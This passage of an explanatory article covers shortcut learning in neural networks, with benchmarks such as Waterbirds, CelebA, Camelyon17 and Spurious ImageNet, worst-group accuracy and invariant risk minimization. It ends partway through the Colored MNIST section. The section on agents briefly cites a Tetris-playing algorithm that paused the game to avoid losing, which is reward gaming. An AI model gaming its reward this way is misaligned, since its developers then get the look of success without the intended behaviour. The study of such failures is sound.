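# Training image classifiers and game agents to learn human concepts instead of shortcuts

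## What is a shortcut, and why do neural networks learn one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "wolf" or "husky". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose strengths (the weights) start at random values. People collect labeled examples rather than writing the labeling rule themselves, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels. Because the procedure scores only that match, the network can learn a rule that gives the right label for a reason its developers didn't intend. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It also occurs in programs that learn to play games, and it causes errors later, when the system encounters a situation where the unintended rule no longer works.

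### The husky and the wolf

In a well-known example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos. They picked the photos by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on image features from Inception, a network Google had already trained. On 60 more photos, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose.

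Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built this bad classifier to see whether people would notice the problem. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right; the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each photo had led to the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Because Ribeiro and colleagues arranged the failure, the experiment doesn't show how often networks go wrong like this. It suggests that people trained in machine learning can miss a shortcut even after seeing two mistakes that point to it.

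The intended concept is the property that people meant the system to detect, which in this example is the kind of animal. The snow is a spurious feature, meaning it accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, such as "snow means wolf".

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It means choosing the weights of a classifier f to minimize the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where x₁ to xₙ are the training pictures, y₁ to yₙ are their labels, and the loss function ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. The loss depends only on the classifier's answers and the labels, not on whether the classifier used the animal or the snow to reach those answers.

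A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature. Two labels and a feature that is either present or absent give four groups. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) uses the common term "majority groups" for those where the feature and label go together as usual (wolves on snow, huskies on grass) and "minority groups" for the others. A classifier that relies on snow does well on average but fails on the minority groups, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. In image classification, an environment is a subset of the data from one set of conditions, such as one hospital.

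*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a real case in which a network learned a shortcut that nobody had deliberately put in the data. A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, it could guess reasonably well whether a patient had pneumonia from the hospital alone.

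Correlations of this kind arise either from an outside variable that influences both the feature and the label or from coincidence, according to the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024). In the X-ray case, the hospital is the outside variable. Coincidence matters most when examples are few. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) models this with a feature that has nothing to do with the class and is present in half of all pictures. The probability that the feature has the same value in all n examples of a class is 2^(1−n), which is 1 for a single example, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Of 1,000 independent features of this sort, about 60 would have the same value in all five examples by chance. Examples of the other class can expose the coincidence, because about half of them will also have that value.

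More data reduces coincidental correlations but does much less to reduce correlations that exist in the world. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network that detects grass will label most photos of cows correctly, however many photos people collect. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts a network could learn.

### Incomplete and complete correlation

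It matters a lot whether any training example breaks the link between the spurious feature and the label. The correlation is complete if none does, as in the 20 photos of huskies and wolves, and incomplete if some do. The table shows two rules applied to two invented training sets of 20 photos each.

| Photo | Correct label | Answer by animal | Answer by snow | Photos in the incomplete set | Photos in the complete set |
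|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | wolf | wolf | wolf | 9 | 10 |
| Husky on grass | husky | husky | husky | 9 | 10 |
| Wolf on grass | wolf | wolf | husky | 1 | 0 |
| Husky on snow | husky | husky | wolf | 1 | 0 |
| **Mistakes by the animal rule** | | | | 0 | 0 |
| **Mistakes by the snow rule** | | | | 2 | 0 |

On the incomplete set, the snow rule makes two mistakes and the animal rule makes none, which gives the animal rule a slight advantage under ERM. That advantage would nearly vanish if the same two exceptions were among 2,000 photos. On the complete set, neither rule makes a mistake, so either can bring the average loss to zero. Another thousand photos of wolves on snow and huskies on grass would not change this. This is underspecification, where several different rules fit the training data equally well. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) altered standard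 benchmarks to make the correlation complete. They expected methods designed for milder correlations to fail there because those methods use only the labeled training data.

Developers usually test a network on a random part of their data that they kept out of training. This doesn't catch the shortcut, because if the full collection has no huskies in snow, neither does the test set. Geirhos and colleagues made a toy version of the problem. In their training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small three-layer network sorted new pictures of the same kind very well, but did no better than random guessing once the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures makes shape the intended rule, even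 if it seems obvious to people, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder.

A network can also learn a shortcut because the spurious feature carries information that the intended feature lacks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this structural failure and contrast it with underspecification. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks. Doctors draw these marks around lesions they judge to be cancerous, and they may know things about the patient that the photo does not show. A network therefore has to use the ink to predict as accurately as possible on such photos. Under underspecification, a classifier that relied on the intended concept would score just as well as one that relied on the shortcut, but ordinary training has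 no way to select it.

To tell the two apart, D'Amour and colleagues retrained several realistic systems, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. If structural conflict were the only cause, all the copies should fail in the same way. Instead, copies that scored alike on ordinary test data behaved differently on stress tests, which probe one particular kind of behavior, and some copies had learned different shortcuts from others. The researchers report this pattern in every application they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging and predictions from health records. So when a developer trains a network once and checks only its test accuracy, the rule it learns depends partly on chance.

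### What counts as a human-like concept

"Learn the concept people had in mind" sounds clear enough for wolves. In general it is less so. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets a low bar: a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. To have learned a concept is to be able to tell, fairly competently, what it applies to, and to perform certain tasks with it. Both come in degrees. He then asks what a network that sorts sweaters from shoes might be going by, and distinguishes four kinds of feature:

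- defining features, such as the shape that makes something a sweater;
- likely cues that people also use, such as shoelaces or the pleats of a sweater;
- likely cues that people do not use, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters;
- spurious features, which are peculiar to the dataset, such as a certain color or background.

Researchers differ on whether relying on texture is a shortcut. A knitted texture is a good sign of a sweater in almost any photo, and Freiesleben counts it as a reliable cue. Geirhos and colleagues count heavy reliance on texture as a shortcut, because standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. These views don't conflict on the facts. Whether texture is good enough depends on which pictures the classifier has to handle, and its users have to decide which pictures those are.

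Freiesleben argues that networks learn some of each of the four. He notes that engineers routinely reuse parts of a network trained for one task in another, and get good results with little new data. This could not work if the network had learned only peculiarities of its first dataset. But he also cites adversarial examples, inputs with a small, deliberate alteration that changes the network's answer. Noise too faint for people to see can change the answer from "panda" to "gibbon", so the answer must depend partly on something that people do not look at.

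Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is a more direct test. Researchers collect pictures with and without a concept, find the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, and check whether shifting the activity in that direction changes the network's answers. This test indicated that a widely used classifier relied on gender to recognize aprons. But TCAV has its own underspecification problem. If basketballs are the only orange things in the sample, the direction meant to represent "basketball" may just represent "orange".

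High test accuracy does not show that a classifier has avoided shortcuts, and choosing between classifiers by test accuracy can mean picking the worse one. In a further experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labeled 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, which is not far above chance. The posts contained header lines and authors' names that gave the answer away, and the web pages did not. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of these giveaways by hand, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

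### Simplicity bias

Underspecification explains how a network can learn a shortcut, but it may not explain why networks learn the shortcut more often than the intended concept when both fit the data. A common explanation for this is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple rules.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network in small steps. At each step, it takes a small batch of examples, computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Suppose the data contain an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs can detect, and a hard one, which several units have to compute together. The weights start small and random. Slightly increasing the weight on the easy feature lowers the loss on most examples, so that weight grows from the first steps. A small change to any one weight does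 little for the hard feature, because the units that compute it are useful only in combination. By the time those units could begin to compute it together, the easy feature already gives the right answer on most examples. The loss on those examples is then close to zero, so they produce only small updates, and little pushes the weights toward the hard feature.

Earlier researchers had mostly seen this tendency as a benefit that helped explain why large networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) set out to show its drawbacks. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. Their artificial datasets combine features of known simplicity. In a linear feature, all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative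 ones on the other, so one cut separates them. In a five-slab feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. One dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly.

To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers replaced a feature's values with random draws, which broke its link to the label, and measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones (1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The score fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the linear feature but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all the slab features at once, so the networks had not used the slabs at all. In another run, the networks still ignored the complex features when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The same networks were able to learn the slabs, and reached 100%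 accuracy with them when the data had no linear feature.

The result also held for artificial images. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit (0 or 1) to a photo of a vehicle (car or truck), so that zero always appeared with a car and one with a truck. Four standard image networks all relied on the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the vehicles.

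Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple, linear feature until it could predict only 95% of the labels, while the complex, seven-slab features could predict all of them. Networks of six sizes still relied on the linear feature and got about 95% of test examples right. Neither combining several independently trained networks nor training on adversarial examples removed this bias toward the simple feature.

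Shah and colleagues' 2020 results come from data they designed, and they present the wider lesson as a conjecture. A preference for simple features leads networks to prefer spurious ones only if spurious features tend to be simpler, which Shah and colleagues call a hypothesis. It is plausible that snow is a simpler feature than a wolf's anatomy, but the hypothesis may not hold everywhere, and where the intended concept is simpler, the same bias helps networks learn it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that the early demonstrations used such contrived data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a "feature" to apply to natural images.

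A later paper, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), proves the order in which a network learns features during training. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they agree, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the spurious feature, which equals the label in most examples and the opposite of the label in a minority share λ. All other entries are noise.

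Training then runs in two stages. At the start, the weight on the third entry in each unit comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight, so every unit moves the network's answer toward the third entry. This spurious weight then grows exponentially. The weights for the true feature grow at a similar rate, but the spurious weight starts this growth larger by a factor of about √d. By the end of the first stage, the network's answer is the third entry for nearly all inputs. In the second and much longer stage, the spurious weight grows more slowly because the network already classifies the majority examples correctly by a wide margin, and its size exponentially suppresses the growth of the true feature. As d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the minority, even though the network is trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the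 third entry carried no information.

The proof covers two-layer networks with small starting weights, large batches and fresh examples at every step. It also requires the minority share λ to shrink toward zero faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, which makes the correlation nearly complete. Only the second stage depends on that condition; the spurious feature also takes an early lead when the minority share is constant. For the constant case, LaBonte and Muthukumar provide simulations rather than a full proof. In these, when the minority is large enough, the spurious weights rise and then partly fall back, and after about 500 steps several units pick up the true feature while others continue to respond to the spurious one.

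They also calculate that, in an idealized single unit, the true feature grows at the rate 2λ(1−λ)·ln((1−λ)/λ), where λ is the minority's share of the examples. The rate is 0.40 for a minority of 10%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%, so the true feature takes longer to overtake the spurious one as the correlation becomes more nearly complete. In practice, networks may never come to use the true feature. In the noisy experiment of Shah and colleagues, relying on the simple feature caused errors on about one example in 20, yet the networks never began to use the better features.

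Which rules are easy to learn also depends on the network. In the toy pictures of stars and moons, the shortcut was location, which a fully connected network can detect directly. A convolutional network could not have learned that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position. Geirhos and colleagues write that the loss function, the training data and the optimization method, all of which a developer can change, also influence which rule a network finds first.

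### Agents, policies and rewards

In a game, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes the state of the game and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Its reward is a number that measures success, and training tries to maximize the total reward. Different policies can earn the same reward. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, "go to the coin" and "go right" do equally well. An agent that has learned to go right will still play competently when the coin is moved, but it will head for the wrong place. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. It differs from the failure caused by a badly designed reward, which Geirhos and colleagues illustrate with an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose.

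## How is reliance on a shortcut measured in an image classifier?

Since an ordinary test set does not reveal a shortcut, researchers need test images in which the spurious feature does not match the label. They can score the classifier separately on such images from the existing test set, or build a new test set with more of them. In both cases, researchers usually have to know beforehand which spurious feature to check.

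### Average, average group and worst-group accuracy

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of birds, with most water birds on water and most land birds on land. One classifier uses only the background, while another uses the bird itself and is right on 90% of the pictures for every combination of bird type and background.

| | Pictures | Right answers, background classifier | Right answers, bird classifier |
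|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on water | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Water birds on land | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Land birds on water | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Land birds on land | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| **Average accuracy** | | 98% | 90% |
| **Average group accuracy** | | 50% | 90% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 90% |

Average accuracy is the share of all pictures that the classifier gets right. The background classifier has the highest average accuracy, although it gets every picture in both small groups wrong. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, so a group of 10 counts as much as a group of 490. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four.

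Average accuracy is Σ p_g·a_g, where p_g is a group's share of the pictures and a_g is the accuracy on that group. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value being averaged, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest average the classifier could get on any mixture of these groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, try to raise this minimum because they don't know what mixture a classifier will meet in use. The minimum holds only if each group keeps the same kind of pictures.

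Changing the test set gives similar information. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) distinguishes evaluation sets that keep the training correlation, break it, or replace it with a different one. Researchers can make all three from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which color is the spurious feature, by recoloring the digits. If the bird test set had 250 pictures in each group, the background classifier would score 50%. If the groups had 10, 490, 490 and 10 pictures, reversing the correlation, it would score 2%. A classifier that simply couldn't tell the birds apart would score near 50%, so a score as low as 2% is strong evidence that a classifier is following the background.

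Small groups make these measurements noisy. With 10 pictures in a group, one picture changes the group's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy numbers, so it tends to be somewhat too low when groups are small.

Worst-group accuracy also misses some errors. Imagine 20 blond men and 1,000 dark-haired men. One classifier recognizes 8 of the blond men and wrongly calls 10 dark-haired men blond. Another recognizes 18 but wrongly calls 80 dark-haired men blond. Worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 90%, while precision (the share of "blond" answers that are correct) falls from 44% to 18%. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this kind of trade-off in real datasets, where classifiers with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. In medical diagnosis, lower precision would mean more false alarms.

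### Waterbirds, CelebA and Camelyon17

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photos, in which each bird's outline was marked, and pasting each one onto a photo of an ocean or lake, or of a bamboo or broadleaf forest. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as water birds and all other species as land birds. In the training set, 95% of each kind have the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show land birds on land and 56 show water birds on land. The 95% rule implies about 1,057 water birds on water and 184 land birds on water.

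Unlike the training set, the 5,794 test images show half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, which leaves enough pictures to score the groups that are rare in training. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy on Waterbirds, they weight each group by its share of the training set, so their figure describes a test set with the training set's correlation between bird and background.

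For their other image task, Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos. The label is whether the person's hair is blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. The training set has 162,770 photos, with 71,629 in the largest group and 1,387 in the smallest, blond men. The researchers could not create more photos of blond men as they had for water birds on land, so the test set also has few of them.

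A standard, pretrained image network, trained on each dataset by empirical risk minimization (ERM), had an average accuracy on new images of 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for Waterbirds and 41.1% for CelebA. On the training images, accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. The network had fitted the 56 Waterbirds training images of water birds on land without learning a rule that worked for new ones, so a developer who checked the small groups only in the training data would have seen nothing wrong.

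Results on Waterbirds are easier to interpret than results on CelebA. The researchers chose the backgrounds, so water birds on land should look like water birds on water apart from the background, and a gap in accuracy between them must come mostly from it. Blond men and blond women in CelebA may differ in hair length, makeup or lighting as well as gender, so low accuracy on blond men doesn't show which of these the network used.

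Camelyon17 poses another kind of test. It belongs to *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. Each image is a small patch from a microscope slide of a lymph node, and the label is whether its center contains tumor tissue. The roughly 450,000 patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Every hospital is an environment:

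- three hospitals supply 302,436 patches for training and 33,560 for validation;
- a fourth supplies 34,904 patches for validation;
- a fifth supplies 85,054 patches for the test, and the researchers chose it because its patches looked the most distinctive.

Half of the patches in each part contain a tumor, so the measure is average accuracy on patches from the fifth hospital rather than accuracy on each combination of label and spurious feature.

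Averaged over ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds, ERM reached 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% on the fourth hospital and 70.3% on the fifth. The standard deviation across runs on the fifth hospital was 6.4 points, so the same system could score very differently there depending on its seed.

To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were just harder to classify, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of the drop. The network may still not have learned a shortcut, because hospitals stain their slides differently and tumor cells in a new stain may look too unfamiliar for it to recognize. Camelyon17 tests whether a classifier works in a new place, which is what users care about, but it isolates the cause of failure less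 precisely than Waterbirds does.

### Finding harmful features in ImageNet

All three datasets start from a difference that researchers already knew about. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for unknown spurious features in ImageNet, the standard dataset of photos in 1,000 classes. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the network predict a class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the network classifies a picture of an empty feeder as "hummingbird".

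Their method splits a network's score for a class into parts. The last hidden layer of their network has 2,048 units, and the class score is the sum of each unit's activity times its weight for that class, plus a constant. For all the training images of one class, the researchers looked for the combinations of these weighted activities that vary most from image to image (principal component analysis). The score for class k then becomes

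f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant,

where α_l(x) is the contribution of combination l to the score of image x. If 15% of the hummingbird photos show a feeder, as Neuhaus and colleagues found, one combination may respond mainly to feeders.

To see what a combination responds to, researchers started from a plain gray image and changed it slightly to make α_l as large as possible. If the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird, but the network still confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful shortcut. This method only works on a network trained to resist adversarial examples. With an ordinary network, the resulting image would be meaningless noise.

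A human reviewer then looked at ten combinations per class, each with its generated picture, the five training photos with the highest α_l, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. The reviewer marked a combination as spurious if the generated picture mostly showed something other than the class object, the five photos all contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the findings, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

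To build the Spurious ImageNet test set, the researchers chose 100 of these features and gathered 75 real photos containing each one from another large collection. They kept a photo only if two people agreed that it contained the feature but not the class object, and at least two of four networks assigned it the wrong class. The set includes photos of graffiti that networks classify as freight cars and of eucalyptus leaves that they classify as koalas.

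The score measures how well a classifier separates these photos from ImageNet test photos that do show the object. For hummingbirds, it is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random test photo of a hummingbird than to a random photo of the spurious feature. This is the AUC, where 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Neuhaus and colleagues average it over the 100 classes.

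The network used for the search scored 0.630. The measure is useful because it can differ between networks with almost the same accuracy. Two much stronger networks reached 87.1% and 87.0% accuracy on ImageNet but scored 0.882 and 0.910. The higher-scoring one had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and flags, are separate classes in that dataset, so training rewarded the network for telling them apart from hummingbirds and flagpoles. It still confused many of the other spurious features.

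A classifier can have a high AUC and still give wrong answers. If it assigns feeders a 60% probability of being hummingbirds and actual hummingbirds 99%, it ranks every pair correctly but labels every feeder a hummingbird. The set also can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary photos, because the researchers kept only photos that had fooled at least two networks.

### Choosing the data for tuning

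Developers usually train a classifier several times with different settings, such as how long to train or how strongly to penalize large weights, and keep the version that does best on validation data. If the validation data have the same correlation as the training data, choosing by average accuracy will favor versions that use the shortcut. Many methods for removing shortcuts avoid this problem by tuning on validation data that have group labels or far more minority examples than a real user would have.

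The worst-group accuracy of ERM can depend heavily on the training settings. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, it was 60.0% with standard settings and long training, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Average accuracy varied only between 93.8% and 97.3%. A new method can therefore seem to give a huge improvement when it is compared with badly tuned ERM.

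Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their Waterbirds validation set is unusual because they balanced its backgrounds too. If its 1,199 images had the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, about 14 would show water birds on land, and one mistake would change the accuracy on that group by seven percentage points. The balanced set has about 140 such images. Balancing also helps a user who ignores the group labels, because a classifier that follows the background scores only about 50% on the balanced set.

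Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 networks. They gave each method the same number of tries, a procedure they took from DomainBed, an earlier test suite for classifiers that face new environments. On six of the datasets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training with an ideal rule that always picked the point with the best worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower than the ideal rule on average, 18.6 points lower on CelebA and 30.9 points lower on a set of chest X-rays.

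They found that a much better rule, which needs no group labels, is to stop training when accuracy on the worst class is highest. On CelebA, this is the lower of two accuracies, one on all blond people and one on all dark-haired people. The rule lost only 1.8 points on average and 5.0 on CelebA. However, it depends on the errors being unevenly spread between the classes. In the example with 1,000 birds, the background classifier gets 490 of the 500 water birds and 490 of the 500 land birds right, so its worst-class accuracy is 98% and the rule would not detect the shortcut.

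Even with this rule, the methods rank differently on the two main benchmarks. The table shows worst-group accuracy when neither the training nor the validation data have group labels.

| Method, as tested by Yang and colleagues | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Mixup (trains on blends of two images) | 77.5% | 57.8% |
| Resampling (shows both classes equally often) | 70.0% | 74.1% |
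| Just Train Twice (gives more weight to examples that a first network got wrong) | 71.2% | 48.3% |

Resampling is the best tested method on CelebA but barely helps on Waterbirds. Mixup helps only on Waterbirds. Just Train Twice does worse than ERM on CelebA, perhaps because its user must choose how much extra weight to give some examples without group labels to show when the weight is too high.

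Camelyon17 shows that validation on one new environment may not be enough either. *WILDS* tested CORAL and invariant risk minimization, two methods meant to make a network less sensitive to differences between environments. On the fourth hospital, both had 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for ERM. On the fifth, ERM had 70.3%, invariant risk minimization 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%. A developer who chose the method with the highest accuracy on the fourth hospital would have picked one that did worse than ERM on the fifth.

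More recent work tests methods under conditions closer to those of a real user. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses scarce training and validation data, both with a very strong spurious correlation. The validation data had so few minority examples that choosing among models and settings became unreliable. Delzer and Bender argue that earlier evaluations, with ample minority examples, overestimated how well the methods work in practice. Some papers now report whether each method used group labels in training, in validation or in both, as the results table in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) does. Scores are only comparable between methods with the same access to these labels.

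### What the benchmarks miss

Waterbirds pictures are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they don't look quite like natural photos. This may matter little for a classifier trained on Waterbirds, since all its training pictures look that way, but it matters more for models that have never trained on the dataset. *SpurLens* (2025), which examines language models that take images as input, warns that they may make mistakes on Waterbirds because the pictures are artificial, whatever the background. All the models it examined did show a gap associated with the background, but the pasting makes it hard to say how much of that gap would remain with natural photos.

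Wrong labels limit the score that an accurate classifier can reach. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the bird species with a "water" or "land" tag for each, and tags the western meadowlark, the eastern towhee and the western wood pewee as water birds. Under the rule of Sagawa and colleagues, all three are land birds. If the tags come from Waterbirds itself, then at about 29 test photos per species, the test group of water birds on land would include about 43 photos of land birds, or around 6% of the group. A classifier that recognized every bird correctly would then score about 94% on that group, not far above the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for their best method in 2019.

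The evidence of label errors is firmer for ImageNet. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found wrong labels on 12.3% of its wildlife images. In the class "kit fox", a particular species, 92% of the photos showed young foxes of other species. Such errors affect Spurious ImageNet because it uses ordinary test photos for comparison. Its own photos may also be mislabeled, because the researchers kept those that networks got wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that selecting images by failure raises the share of label errors in a benchmark. Neuhaus and colleagues reduced this risk by having two people check each photo.

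Waterbirds and CelebA each measure reliance on one spurious feature that the researchers named in advance. A network that stopped using the background but started using some other cue that accompanies water birds could still get an excellent worst-group score. Neither dataset would show whether a network relied on texture more than shape, for example, which takes separate tests. Both datasets also include training images that break the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, so they don't cover the case where the two are completely correlated. HappyFaces is one of the benchmarks for that case.

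The search through ImageNet is much broader, but its results depend on the criteria. An earlier search by other researchers found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, nearly twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found, because it didn't require a feature to trigger the class by itself. It still missed the bird feeder.

Papers from May and October 2026 still test new methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, about seven years after Sagawa and colleagues introduced these tasks. With so many methods tested on the same images, some will score well partly because they happen to suit those images. Small differences in score are also weak evidence that one method is better, because the worst group has a limited number of test photos. Sagawa and colleagues report that this alone gives their best results a standard deviation of 1.1 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA.

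Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark often performed poorly on another, and concluded that some benchmarks don't meaningfully measure a method's performance. They advise practitioners to choose the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to their own problem, rather than the one with the best overall results.

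## Can training across several environments remove a shortcut?

A spurious correlation is often stronger in some places than in others. Cows may nearly always stand on grass in photos from one country but often stand in city streets in photos from another. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains one classifier on data from several environments and penalizes it for relying on features whose relation to the label changes between them. Developers have to know which environment each example comes from, but not what the spurious feature is.

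### How invariant risk minimization works

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object to the common practice of pooling and shuffling data from different sources before training, because it discards information about which correlations vary between sources. Suppose 80% of the cows in one environment stand in green pastures, and 90% in another. The difference suggests that the link between pastures and cows is spurious, whereas a cow's shape should be an equally good guide in both environments.

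IRM splits the network into a representation Φ, which turns a picture into a set of numbers, and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into an answer. The full predictor is written w∘Φ. The goal is a representation for which the same w is the best possible classifier in every environment. For the usual loss functions, the best answer for a given set of numbers is the average label of the pictures that produce them, so one classifier can be best everywhere only if this average is the same in every environment. A representation that includes the grass fails this test because the share of cows among pictures with grass differs between countries.

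Written as an optimization problem, IRM has two levels:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

on the condition that, in every training environment e, no other classifier w̄ gives a lower R_e(w̄∘Φ).

R_e is the average loss in environment e. Without the condition, the problem would be ERM with equal weight on each environment. The condition makes the problem hard to solve because it contains a separate minimization for every environment, and each solution depends on Φ.

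Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ( dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

- Φ is now the whole network, and its output is the score for the picture.
- w is a single number that multiplies the score. Training keeps it fixed at 1.
- The derivative is the rate at which the loss in environment e would change if all the scores grew slightly. It is zero when no small rescaling would lower the loss there.
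- λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

Arjovsky and colleagues use the squared derivative as the penalty because, in their example, it changes smoothly at the point where the representation stops using the spurious feature, so training can approach that point in small steps. They rejected a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment, because it jumps at that point.

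### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, the set of red and green handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then colored the digits so that color matched the resulting label at a different rate in each environment.

| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
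|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Color agrees with the label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

In the pooled training data, color predicts 85% of the labels and shape only 75%. Combining the two doesn't help, because when they disagree, color is right about 65% of the time. Always following color is therefore the most accurate rule on the training data, but it is wrong on 90% of the test pictures. The design depends on the random label flips, because without them shape would predict every label and ERM would favor it over color.

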